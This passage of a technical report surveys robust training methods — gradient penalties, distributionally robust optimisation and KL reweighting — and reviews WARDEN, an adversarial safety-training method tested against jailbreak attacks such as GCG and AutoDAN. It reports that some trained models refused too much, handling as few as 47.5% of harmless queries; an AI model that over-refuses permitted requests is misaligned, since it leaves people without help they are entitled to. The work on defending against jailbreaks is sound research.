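The second term penalises the gradient norm, so for small ε, training on the worst variant is nearly equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on how steeply the loss changes around each known example. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the penalty is half as strong when training averages the loss on the original and the loss on its worst variant.

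The equivalence requires a smooth loss, meaning its gradient changes at a limited rate. The error is then of order ε². Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) show this in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, which also covers shifts of the whole data distribution. They warn that the linear approximation can miss the worst perturbation when the radius is moderate or large.

When ε is 0.7, the worst step changes the label the detector assigns, and the penalised loss can be far below the worst-case loss. With weights (3, 4), the worst-case loss is 0.974 and the penalised loss is 0.215. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the worst-case loss to 5.007, because the detector now misclassifies the variant with high confidence, but the penalised loss falls to almost zero. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by making the detector more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

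Ma and colleagues saw that a gradient penalty would be ineffective if computed at a confidently classified example, so they computed theirs at a point partway towards the worst variant. Their method greatly improved resistance to ordinary gradient searches on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack still exposed weaknesses. Results for a gradient penalty are hard to trust unless the test includes attacks that work even when the gradient is small.

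By that standard, the best evidence for the penalty comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024). They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet with a gradient-norm penalty and no perturbed images. They compared it with a network trained against a three-step search and used AutoAttack for every attacked result. The perturbation limits apply to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

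| Training | Unaltered | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty recovered about 92% of the robustness from adversarial training, with 63% of the compute per batch. The gap in robustness widens as the attack gets larger, as expected from the first-order derivation. The comparison at the two smaller attack limits may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarial training used changes of 4/255.

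The smoothness condition matters in practice. Older image networks often use ReLU, a function with a corner at zero. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and robustness barely improved. When a smooth function replaced ReLU, the penalised network performed about as well as an adversarially trained one. This may explain why earlier attempts to use the penalty on large datasets had poor results. The experiment does not show whether flattening the loss around only five examples would protect much of the space between them.

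### Random variants produce a similar penalty

A search by sampling never computes an input gradient, but Gong and colleagues prove that MaxUp, which trains on the worst of m random variants, can have the same effect. Suppose the variants are independent draws of Gaussian noise around x, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the loss is twice differentiable in the input. Then the expected loss on the worst draw is

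$$\ell(x)+c_{m,\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_2+O(\sigma^2)$$

The constant $c_{m,\sigma}$ lies between 0.23 and 1.41 times σ√(ln m). To first order, each draw changes the loss by the gradient's length times a normal random number with standard deviation σ, and MaxUp keeps the largest of the m changes. Ordinary augmentation averages the changes instead, so the upward and downward ones cancel, the penalty disappears, and only terms of order σ² remain.

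The penalty grows slowly with the number of draws, as its constant rises from about 1.03σ for four draws to 1.87σ for twenty. Random noise also lies mostly in directions that barely affect the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of about 55σ, but to first order the most harmful of four draws raises the loss only as much as a step of length 1.03σ along the gradient. The theorem covers small Gaussian noise and does not extend to pasted patches, rotations or rewordings.

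### Three operations that are easy to confuse

Papers use "gradient normalisation" for changes to the input search and for changes to the model update, and the gradient-norm penalty has a similar name. These operations treat a well-fitted example quite differently. The table shows the result of applying each one to the detector's original input, where the loss is 0.049, with ε set to 0.5.

| Operation | What it changes | Effect on the fitted example |
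|---|---|---|
| Normalising the search step | How far the input moves | The input moves the full 0.5, and training uses a loss of 0.474 |
| Penalising gradient length | The training loss | The loss gains 0.119, an addition that fades as the fit improves |
| Rescaling gradients in the update | How far the weights move | The update becomes about 21 times longer but keeps its direction |

Rescaling the update cannot replace the search. The original input's second coordinate is zero, so an update on it leaves the second weight at 4, however long the step. An update on the variant (0.7, −0.4) raises the first weight and lowers the second, which makes the detector less sensitive to the second coordinate.

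Rescaled updates are common in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose some knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that gradients shrink late in unlearning and progress slows. Its method divides each unlearning gradient by its length to keep the strength of the updates constant. This improved results and made tuning easier.

Rescaling can also balance two losses. As *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, when the gradients for forgetting and retaining differ greatly in length, the longer one dominates the update whatever its relevance. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) proposes a method called NGDiff, which divides each gradient by its own length before combining them:

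$$\frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert}-\frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert}$$

Here $g_R$ is the gradient of the loss on retained data and $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on data to forget. To first order, a small step against this combination never raises the retain loss or lowers the forget loss. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a result on the TOFU unlearning benchmark in which NGDiff kept 40% more of a Llama 2 model's usefulness than standard methods at a comparable level of forgetting.

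Refusal training should lower both losses, so the equivalent update would add the two normalised gradients. That could stop a large loss on the harmful examples from dominating the update, but the five fraud requests would still get half the weight long after the model had learned to refuse them and their variants, which might encourage over-refusal. Normalising the search step does not have this side effect, because if the worst variant within reach already has a low loss, its gradient in the model update stays small. Defences against harmful fine-tuning use normalised steps through the weights for a different purpose.

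## What does distributionally robust optimisation add?

The training described so far finds the worst variant of each known bad example separately and averages the losses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution of data in a chosen set:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

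The ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every distribution the developer wants protection against. With five fraud requests, the observed distribution gives each request a probability of one fifth. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only that distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so an ambiguity set defined by these two values always includes some implausible distributions. Later researchers therefore built the ambiguity set around the data, including every distribution within a stated distance, called the radius, of the observed one. Some measures of distance only allow the known examples to be reweighted,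 but the Wasserstein distance also allows them to move, so the ambiguity set can include distributions with inputs that nobody has collected.

### Moving the mass of three examples

The linear detector from the previous section, with weights (3, 4), gives three known harmful inputs scores of 3, 2 and 0.5. Each input holds a third of the probability mass. The detector labels all three correctly, with losses of 0.05, 0.13 and 0.47, which average 0.217. The weight vector has length 5, so moving an input by 0.2 in the worst direction lowers its score by 1.

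The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it moves. With three equally weighted examples, moving one by 0.6 takes a third of 0.6, or 0.2, which is the same work as moving all three by 0.2. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 contains every distribution that the developer can reach with at most 0.2 of work. Changing a label is usually defined to take infinite work, so a harmful example keeps its harmful label when it moves.

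This is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. The distance of order p raises each movement to the power p before averaging, then takes the p-th root:

$$W_p(Q,P_n)=\Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $P_n$ is the observed distribution of n examples, and the expectation is over the mass that the plan moves from x to x′. A higher order penalises long moves more heavily, and order ∞ limits the longest move. The table shows the worst distribution in a ball of radius 0.2 for each of three orders.

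| Order | What the radius limits | Worst way to move the examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | The longest move | Each example moves 0.20 | 0.471 |
| 2 | The root mean square move | They move 0.02, 0.07 and 0.34 | 0.563 |
| 1 | The average move | A tiny share of the mass moves very far | Approaches 1.217 |

Under order ∞, each example may move by up to 0.2 regardless of the others, which is ordinary adversarial training with ε = 0.2. Under order 2, the examples share a budget, and most of it goes to the weakest one. If a developer had five requests, the search would concentrate on the one the model refuses least reliably.

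Order 1 gives strange results because it lets the search split an example and move only part of its mass. Moving 1% of the total mass by a distance of 20, an average of 0.2 across all the mass, raises the average loss to 1.207. Moving a smaller share further brings the loss closer to 1.217. The detector's decision on the best-fitted example changes after a move of only 0.6, so an input 20 units away is hardly a plausible variant of the same harm.

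### Turning one large search into many small ones

Nobody can search through every distribution in a ball one by one. Duality, the replacement of a constrained problem by an equivalent one with a price on the constraint, breaks the search into parts. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, use this form for a ball of finite order p and radius ε:

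$$\max_{W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^{p}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x}\big[\ell(x,y_i;\theta)-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^{p}\big]\Big\}$$

The parameter γ sets the penalty for moving examples. For a given γ, the search can move each example separately to the point where the loss minus the penalty is highest. Minimising over γ then finds the value at which the examples together use the allowed budget. In the order-2 example, that value is about 5.7 per unit of squared distance.

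The formula requires a loss that grows no faster than the p-th power of distance. Otherwise, moving a tiny amount of probability mass far enough makes the worst-case loss infinite, as with squared error in an order-1 ball.

For order ∞, Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is exactly the highest loss within distance ε of each example, averaged over the examples. DRO therefore includes ordinary adversarial training as a special case, but at that order it adds nothing to it and doesn't make the inner search easier. Wang and colleagues, who start from the same equivalence in their work on regularised adversarial training, note that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient method can find it in every case.

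Fixing the penalty weight γ can make the search easier. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the penalty for moving an example curves upwards faster than the loss does, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. For the detector with squared distance, any γ above 3.125 is enough. However, a high γ also keeps the examples close to their starting points, which is a disadvantage for a developer looking for unfamiliar forms of a harm.

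### Adding hard examples in rounds

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018), Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues present the method closest to the one in this report's title. They wanted image models trained on one kind of picture to work on other kinds, such as pictures taken in different weather, without any examples of the new kinds. To do this, they wanted large, visible changes that keep the picture's meaning, whereas much work on adversarial training looks for changes too small for a person to notice.

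They start from the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training distribution. Because the maximum over distributions is intractable, they replace the hard limit with a fixed price γ, which gives the penalised form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,y;\theta)]-\gamma\,D_\theta(Q,P_0)\Big\}$$

$P_0$ is the training distribution and $D_\theta$ is the transport cost. Duality again splits the search into a separate problem for each example, which is to maximise the loss minus γ times the cost of moving that example. Lowering γ allows larger changes.

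Distance between pixels is a poor measure of change in meaning, because colouring the background of a digit changes many pixels and leaves the digit the same. Volpi and colleagues therefore measure distance between features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. If g(x) is the feature vector of image x, moving x to x′ costs

$$c_\theta(x,x')=\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2$$

and changing the label costs infinity. The search still changes pixels, but the price depends on how far the features move.

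Training then proceeds in K rounds, followed by a final stretch of ordinary training:

1. Update the model on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps. For digits this was 100 steps with 32 images each.
2. Hold the model fixed and draw as many examples from the current dataset as the original dataset contained.
3. Change each drawn image by gradient ascent on its loss minus γ times its transport cost. For digits this took 15 steps.
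4. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels, and begin the next round.
5. After the last round, train on the enlarged dataset.

After four rounds, the dataset is five times its original size. Later rounds can change images that earlier rounds changed, so some examples move further from the originals than one search could take them. The method searches only once per round, which takes much less computation than searching before every update. But images that were hard for the model when the search produced them may no longer be hard by the end of training.

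The search does not normalise the gradient, so it moves well-fitted examples very little. Volpi and colleagues show that, for large γ, the features move by approximately the loss gradient divided by γ, with a correction for curvature. With the detector and γ = 10, the input with a score of 0.5 moves 0.41, and the one with a score of 3 moves 0.03. If a model already refuses all five fraud requests with high confidence, the search will produce five near-copies. In the digit experiments, the first search ran after only 100 updates, so the network was probably still unsure enough to give useful gradients.

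### The digit experiments

The main experiment trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits, which have plain backgrounds, and tested it on four other collections of digits. The last column below shows the best result from 44 combinations of γ and the number of rounds. The best setting was chosen after the test, so this result overstates what a developer could expect.

| Test images | Ordinary training | One round, γ = 1 | Four rounds, γ = 1 | Best setting |
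|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% | 34.6% |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| USPS (other handwritten digits) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% |

Four rounds of augmentation raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points on the three collections that look least like MNIST, but the network still misread about two thirds of the house numbers. On USPS, which resembles MNIST, no setting did better than ordinary training. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the focus on the worst case, which leads the search away from kinds of image close to the training data.

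They also compared feature distance with pixel distance, using one round and γ = 10,000. Feature distance gave better results on unseen collections, which supports the choice of a learned distance. The penalty on movement may have had little effect, because changing γ from a millionth to ten thousand hardly affected the results. With four rounds, accuracy on house numbers stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% without a clear trend. The small number of search steps probably limited movement more than γ did, so the theory for large γ may describe the experiment poorly.

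A developer could not have tuned γ anyway, because that requires examples of the unseen kind. The team instead trained several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the most confident prediction. This improved accuracy in several tests, but again not on USPS.

A second experiment, on labelling the parts of simulated street scenes, gave less consistent results. Each network trained on 900 images from one place and one condition, and was scored from 0 to 100 on how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The method raised the average score from 11.7 to 20.5 for networks trained on a highway at night and tested in a New York-like city, but lowered it from 15.8 to 13.5 for networks trained on the city in spring and tested on the highway. Training on night images strongly biased the ordinary network towards dark scenes, so the method may help most when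 the training data are obviously narrow.

Five requests for fake bank emails are also a narrow training set, but even the narrowest of these experiments had hundreds of training images. Every digit in the test collections also belonged to one of the ten classes in the training data. A house number is therefore like a known harm in a new form, and the experiments included nothing like a new kind of harm.

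### A gradient penalty for the whole dataset

Gao and colleagues prove that the gradient-norm penalty for single examples has a counterpart for whole distributions. The worst-case expected loss in a Wasserstein ball is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_x\ell_i\rVert_*^{\,p_*}\Big)^{1/p_*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p_*}=1$$

The order p determines how the penalty combines the lengths of the examples' gradients. Order ∞ uses their average, order 2 their root mean square, and order 1 the largest. In the three-example case, the lengths are 0.24, 0.60 and 1.89, which give the following estimates.

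| Order | How the penalty combines the gradients | Estimated worst-case loss | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Average, 0.91 | 0.398 | 0.471 |
| 2 | Root mean square, 1.15 | 0.447 | 0.563 |
| 1 | Largest, 1.89 | 0.594 | 1.217 |

The approximation becomes exact only as the number of examples grows and the radius shrinks to zero, with the error shrinking faster than the radius. For the usual kind of smoothness, where the gradient changes at a limited rate, the order must be at least 2. For order 1, the loss must have a limited slope and the true distribution must have a continuous density.

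The density condition explains the poor estimate for order 1. The detector's loss has a maximum slope of 5, but the steepest slope at the three examples is only 1.89. With enough examples from a continuous distribution, some would land where the slope is close to its maximum, so the steepest observed slope would be a good estimate of it. A handful of examples may easily miss those places.

For linear models and many common losses, Gao and colleagues give an exact result for order 1 that doesn't need many examples. The worst-case loss is the average loss plus a penalty of ε times the length of the weight vector. For the detector, this gives 0.217 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.217. Unlike a penalty on the gradients at the examples, this penalty does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. Multiplying the weights by ten raises it from 1 to 10. Deep networks have no equally simple formula.

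### Between the worst variant and the average one

Wang and colleagues start from adversarial training, but spread each example over all the points within distance ε instead of moving it to the single worst one. Points with higher loss get more weight, and a second penalty discourages the weights from becoming too uneven. A parameter, here called τ, sets the strength of that penalty. In one version, the loss for each example becomes

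$$\tau\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\exp\big(\ell(x',y;\theta)/\tau\big)\Big]$$

where x′ is a random point within distance ε of the example. Take the fraud request from earlier whose four variants had losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9, and treat the variants as the possible points. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.26, and the failing variant supplies 91% of the weight in the update. With τ = 5, it gives 0.68 and the failing variant supplies 32%. As τ approaches zero the result approaches the maximum, 1.9, and as τ grows it approaches the average, 0.625.

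The same parameter controls which penalty appears when ε and τ are both small. To first order, moving to a random point changes the loss by ε∇ℓ·b, where b is a random vector of length at most one. What matters is how large these changes are compared with τ:

- If ε/τ grows without limit, the largest change dominates. The penalty is then ε times the average gradient norm, as in ordinary adversarial training.
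- If ε/τ falls to zero, the weights stay nearly even and positive and negative changes cancel. What remains is a penalty on the variance of ∇ℓ·b, multiplied by ε²/2τ.
- If ε/τ approaches a fixed positive number, the penalty lies between these two.

All three results require a smooth loss. The variance result also needs the penalty on uneven weights to be smooth and curved near even weighting, as it is in this version.

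The variance penalty is weaker for two reasons. With Euclidean distance in d dimensions, the variance is the squared gradient length divided by d + 2, or 1/770 of the squared length when d = 768. Squaring also makes the penalty shrink faster as the model fits an example better. Raising τ to make training smoother therefore also reduces the pressure to correct rare failures.

Wang and colleagues set τ to twice the radius in tests on MNIST and two similar image collections. Their networks made fewer errors than networks trained on variants from one-step or multi-step gradient searches, especially when the test perturbations were large. The tests used random noise and 15-step gradient attacks, so they could have missed weaknesses like those AutoAttack has exposed in other defences.

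A small experiment in balancing a pole on a moving cart offers some evidence that robustness can extend beyond the perturbations used in training. Training perturbed the states the controller was expected to reach, while the test changed the physics. When the pole was twice as heavy, the ordinary controller's average score fell from 469 to 188, and the robust controller's fell from 487 to 394. These averages come from ten trials of a very simple task.

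### How large must the ball be?

DRO offers a guarantee that average-loss training does not. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the true expected loss. In that case, a developer who reduces the worst-case loss to 0.1 knows that the true expected loss is at most 0.1. The ambiguity set has to be large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability.

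Suppose the n examples are independent draws from the true distribution, which has d dimensions and rarely produces extreme values. With more than two dimensions and enough examples, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − q if its radius is at least

$$r=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/q)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of dimensions and on how rare extreme values are. The exponent 1/d is the problem, because each example can only account for the probability near it, and the volume within distance r of an example is proportional to $r^d$. Halving r therefore means that covering the same space takes $2^d$ times as many examples.

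| Dimensions | Increase in examples needed to halve the radius | Radius with 5,000 examples, relative to five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 50% |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ times | 93% |
| 768 | About 10²³¹ times | 99% |

The last column assumes that the formula already holds for five examples. Some small language models use embeddings of length 768, and at that length a thousand times as many examples would reduce the radius by about 1%. The effective number of dimensions may be much smaller, because real requests do not fill the whole space. But even ten dimensions would be a serious problem for a developer with five examples.

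With very few examples, when n is smaller than $\ln(c_1/q)/c_2$, the exponent depends instead on how quickly extreme values become rare. The fraction in the brackets is then greater than one, and so is the radius. If all the data lie within a distance of one from the origin, no two distributions are more than two apart, so the ball contains a large part of all possible distributions. The guarantee still holds, but there may be no model that performs well on every distribution in the ball.

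These requirements also conflict with the gradient penalty. The penalty approximates DRO well only when the radius is small, but the guarantee needs a large radius when there are few examples. A developer with five examples can choose a small radius and get a useful penalty, but should not then claim that the ball contains the true distribution.

The exponent is essentially the best possible for a guarantee of this type, but other results avoid it. Kuhn and colleagues describe results for linear models in which the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of dimension, because only the direction that affects the score matters. Other results bound the loss directly, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, and reach the same rate by limiting the model's complexity. That limit can be hard to make useful for a large neural network, and with only five examples,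 $1/\sqrt{n}$ is still 0.45.

### Why the ball may not reach another harm

Even the best of these bounds applies only to the distribution the examples came from. If the five requests are a random sample of requests for fake bank emails, the bound covers other such requests. More examples from the same source would tighten the bound but not extend it to other kinds of request, such as those for forged invoices.

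The ball can still cover a shift to a new kind of request, because the worst-case loss applies to every distribution inside it. But to include a distribution made up entirely of forged-invoice requests, its radius must be at least the distance from the five examples to those requests. A ball that large probably also includes harmless requests. A question about how to recognise a fake bank email, for instance, may lie closer to the five examples than a request for a forged invoice does. The infinite cost of changing a label does not prevent mislabelling, because a moved example keeps the label "harmful" even if its text has become harmless.

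Balls of finite order include distributions in which a small share of requests comes from far away, but this gives less protection than it appears to because the guarantee applies only to the average loss. If the worst-case average loss is 0.05 and 1% of requests concern a new harm, the loss on that 1% could be as high as 5, at which the model would refuse those requests with a probability of only 0.7%.

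### Could a learned distance bring related harms together?

One reply is that these distances depend on how the developer measures them. Two requests with no words in common may be close in a model's features if both ask for help in deceiving someone for money, so a ball of modest radius in feature space could contain both. The digit experiments give this some support, since feature distance worked better than pixel distance on unseen collections.

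However, the network that produced those features was trained on 10,000 labelled digits. Five examples can't teach a network which differences matter for harm. A pretrained language model starts with much richer features, but they may reflect the wrong property, such as the sentence patterns that the classifiers in *False Sense of Security* relied on. A distance based on those patterns would place harmless requests with a familiar form inside the ball and leave harmful requests with an unfamiliar form outside it.

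Another difficulty arises when the distance comes from the model being trained. In the method of Volpi and colleagues, the loss depends on an image only through the same features that determine the distance. If the features already place a forged-invoice request very close to a fake bank email, the model will give them similar losses, and ordinary training on the email will already reduce much of the loss on the request. DRO can still add a margin of safety around the known example, but it adds little for a related harm that the features place far away, where the developer most needs help.

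Measuring distance with a separate, fixed model would avoid that circularity. The developer could then check whether a suitable radius exists by setting aside examples of a related harm, along with harmless requests that resemble the known harmful examples. If the related harm is closer to the known examples, a ball can include it and exclude the harmless requests. Otherwise, no radius will separate them.

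## Does giving more weight to the hardest examples help?

A Wasserstein ball lets examples move, but other common ambiguity sets change only the weight of each example. Reweighting is easier because it doesn't require searching for new inputs, but it can't add a form of harm that is missing from the training data.

### How the weights follow from the losses

Many of these sets use an f-divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from the observed distribution P:

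$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q}{P}\right)\right]$$

The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, and Q/P is the factor by which Q raises or lowers an example's probability. The divergence is infinite if Q gives nonzero probability to an input that has zero probability under P. For the developer with five fraud requests, every distribution in the set therefore consists of the same five requests with different weights. A past-tense rewrite of one of them is outside the set, however large the radius.

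The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for which f(t) = t ln t, gives a simple formula for the weights. Suppose example i has loss $\ell_i$ and weight $q_i$, and the n weights add up to one. The inner maximisation chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\ln(nq_i)$$

The first sum is the weighted loss. The second is the KL divergence from equal weights, and τ, called the temperature, is the price of that divergence. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one example to another gains nothing, so $\ell_i-\tau(\ln(nq_i)+1)$ has the same value for every example. Subtracting this expression for example j from the one for example i gives $\ln(q_i/q_j)=(\ell_i-\ell_j)/\tau$, and therefore

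$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Substituting these weights back gives a worst-case loss of $\tau\ln\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\big)$, the same formula that smoothed adversarial training applies to points around an example. The table shows the result for three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The last column includes the divergence penalty.

| Temperature | Weights | Resulting loss |
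|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.83, the average |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.55 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Near zero | 0, 0, 1 | 2.0, the maximum |

A developer can also fix the radius of the KL ball, which then determines the temperature. For these losses, a radius of 0.1 gives a temperature of about 1.9 and puts 55% of the weight on the hardest example. If training reduces all three losses to a tenth of their original values, the fixed radius lowers the temperature to 0.19 and keeps the same weights. By contrast, a fixed temperature of 1 would give the hardest example only 37%, close to an even share.

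### Weighting the variants of one example

The same formula can weight the variants of a single known example. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* tests this with a temperature of 1. The image experiments used ten variants of each picture, made by cropping and flipping. Compared with equal weights on the same number of variants, the KL weights raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, with no increase in training time.

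For text, the team hid 40% of the words in each sentence and had BERT, an early language model, fill the gaps. On eight language-understanding tasks, the average test score was 79.6 without augmentation, 79.7 with equal weights and 80.5 with KL weights. The gains are modest but fairly consistent. The team did not test training on the single worst variant, so the results show only that weighting by loss can do better than a plain average.

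### WARDEN

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, applied KL weights to safety training. Their method, WARDEN, works on top of three existing methods called CAT, CAPO and MixAT, all of which shift a prompt's embeddings to find a harmful variant. These methods average the losses on the variants in each batch. WARDEN leaves the search alone and replaces the average:

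$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\tau\ge\kappa}\;\Big\{(\tau-\kappa)\rho+\tau\ln\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on the variant of example i, B is the number of examples in the batch, and ρ is the radius of the KL ball. The constant κ stops the temperature from falling to zero, where the formula breaks down. CAT and MixAT also use a retain set, and WARDEN adds the loss on that set without reweighting it. CAPO discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour instead of using a retain set.

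WARDEN sets the temperature in one of two ways. The learned version starts at a chosen value and adjusts it by gradient descent alongside the model's weights. The solved version finds the best temperature from scratch for each batch, which takes little compute because the objective is convex in that single variable.

The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They used four types of attack: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN, which automatically generates readable jailbreak prompts, and GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens. They also measured how well the models handled 40 simple harmless queries. The table gives the average success rate across the four attacks, with the harmless-query score in brackets.

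| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned temperature | Solved temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% (90%) | 3.9% (100%) | 6.3% (97.5%) |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% (97.5%) | 19.8% (55%) | 12.1% (47.5%) |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% (97.5%) | 0% (100%) | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% (100%) | 5.6% (95%) | 5.8% (95%) |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.12% (97.5%) | 38.63% (95%) | 20.63% (95%) |
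| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6% (97.5%) | 7.8% (97.5%) | 6.5% (97.5%) |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0% (85%) | 0.3% (97.5%) | 0.1% (97.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% (100%) | 0% (65%) | 4.5% (100%) |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1% (90%) | 1.3% (100%) | – |

The clearest improvement is on Mistral-7B with CAPO. With reweighting, plain harmful requests succeeded for 13 of the 40 behaviours instead of 27, and GCG attacks succeeded for 11 instead of 22. But CAPO was a weak starting point on this model. CAT without reweighting had an average attack success rate of 10%, about half that of CAPO with WARDEN, so the choice of base method mattered more than the reweighting.

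Many of the other differences are small. With 40 behaviours, one behaviour changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points and the average by about 0.6 points, though the rate for human-written jailbreaks changes in smaller steps. On Zephyr-7B with CAT, the solved temperature reduced GCG successes from nine behaviours to eight. Retraining the same base method can change the result by more than this. The published CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.25%, while the version Zhang and colleagues trained had 6.25%.

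Some of the protection came from models refusing too much. The Llama-3-8B variant that stopped every attack handled only 65% of the harmless queries well, down from 100%. The paper presents this as the main exception, but Zephyr-7B with CAPO dropped further, from 97.5% to 47.5%. CAPO's lack of a retain set may have contributed to that drop, but it cannot fully explain the excessive refusals, since Llama-3-8B lost 35 points with CAT, which has a retain set.

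Further tests on Mistral-7B with CAPO compared ways of setting the temperature. Average attack success was 53.6% when the temperature parameter was fixed at 5, 36.9% when it started at 5 and was learned during training, and about 20.6% when the temperature was solved for. The solved temperature dropped quickly, which fits the idea that a fixed or slowly changing temperature weights examples nearly evenly.

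The 17-point gap between the fixed and learned versions is harder to explain. Under the paper's update rule, each step lowers the temperature by at most the learning rate times the radius. With the reported learning rate of 0.001 and radius of 0.1, a drop of 1 would take at least 10,000 steps. If the code follows that rule, the two versions used very similar temperatures, and some of the gap is probably due to variation between training runs. The fixed version also did worse than CAPO without WARDEN, although its nearly even weights should have given a similar result.

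Widening the ball did not always help either. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, perhaps because a few examples then dominated each batch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training does not guarantee protection against substantially different ones.

### What if the model already fits every example?

Reweighting can only help if the model can't fit all the examples well at once. If a model refuses all five fraud requests with near certainty, all five losses are close to zero and no choice of weights makes much difference.

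Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, examined this problem in group DRO, which gives weights to whole groups of examples and minimises the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group g. A safety developer could group examples by kind of harm, or by form, such as direct, translated and past-tense requests. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of these groups, but no group the developer has not collected. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it exponentially with the group's loss. This added less than 5% to training time.

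The experiments used datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The table shows test accuracy on the group where the model was least accurate.

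| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
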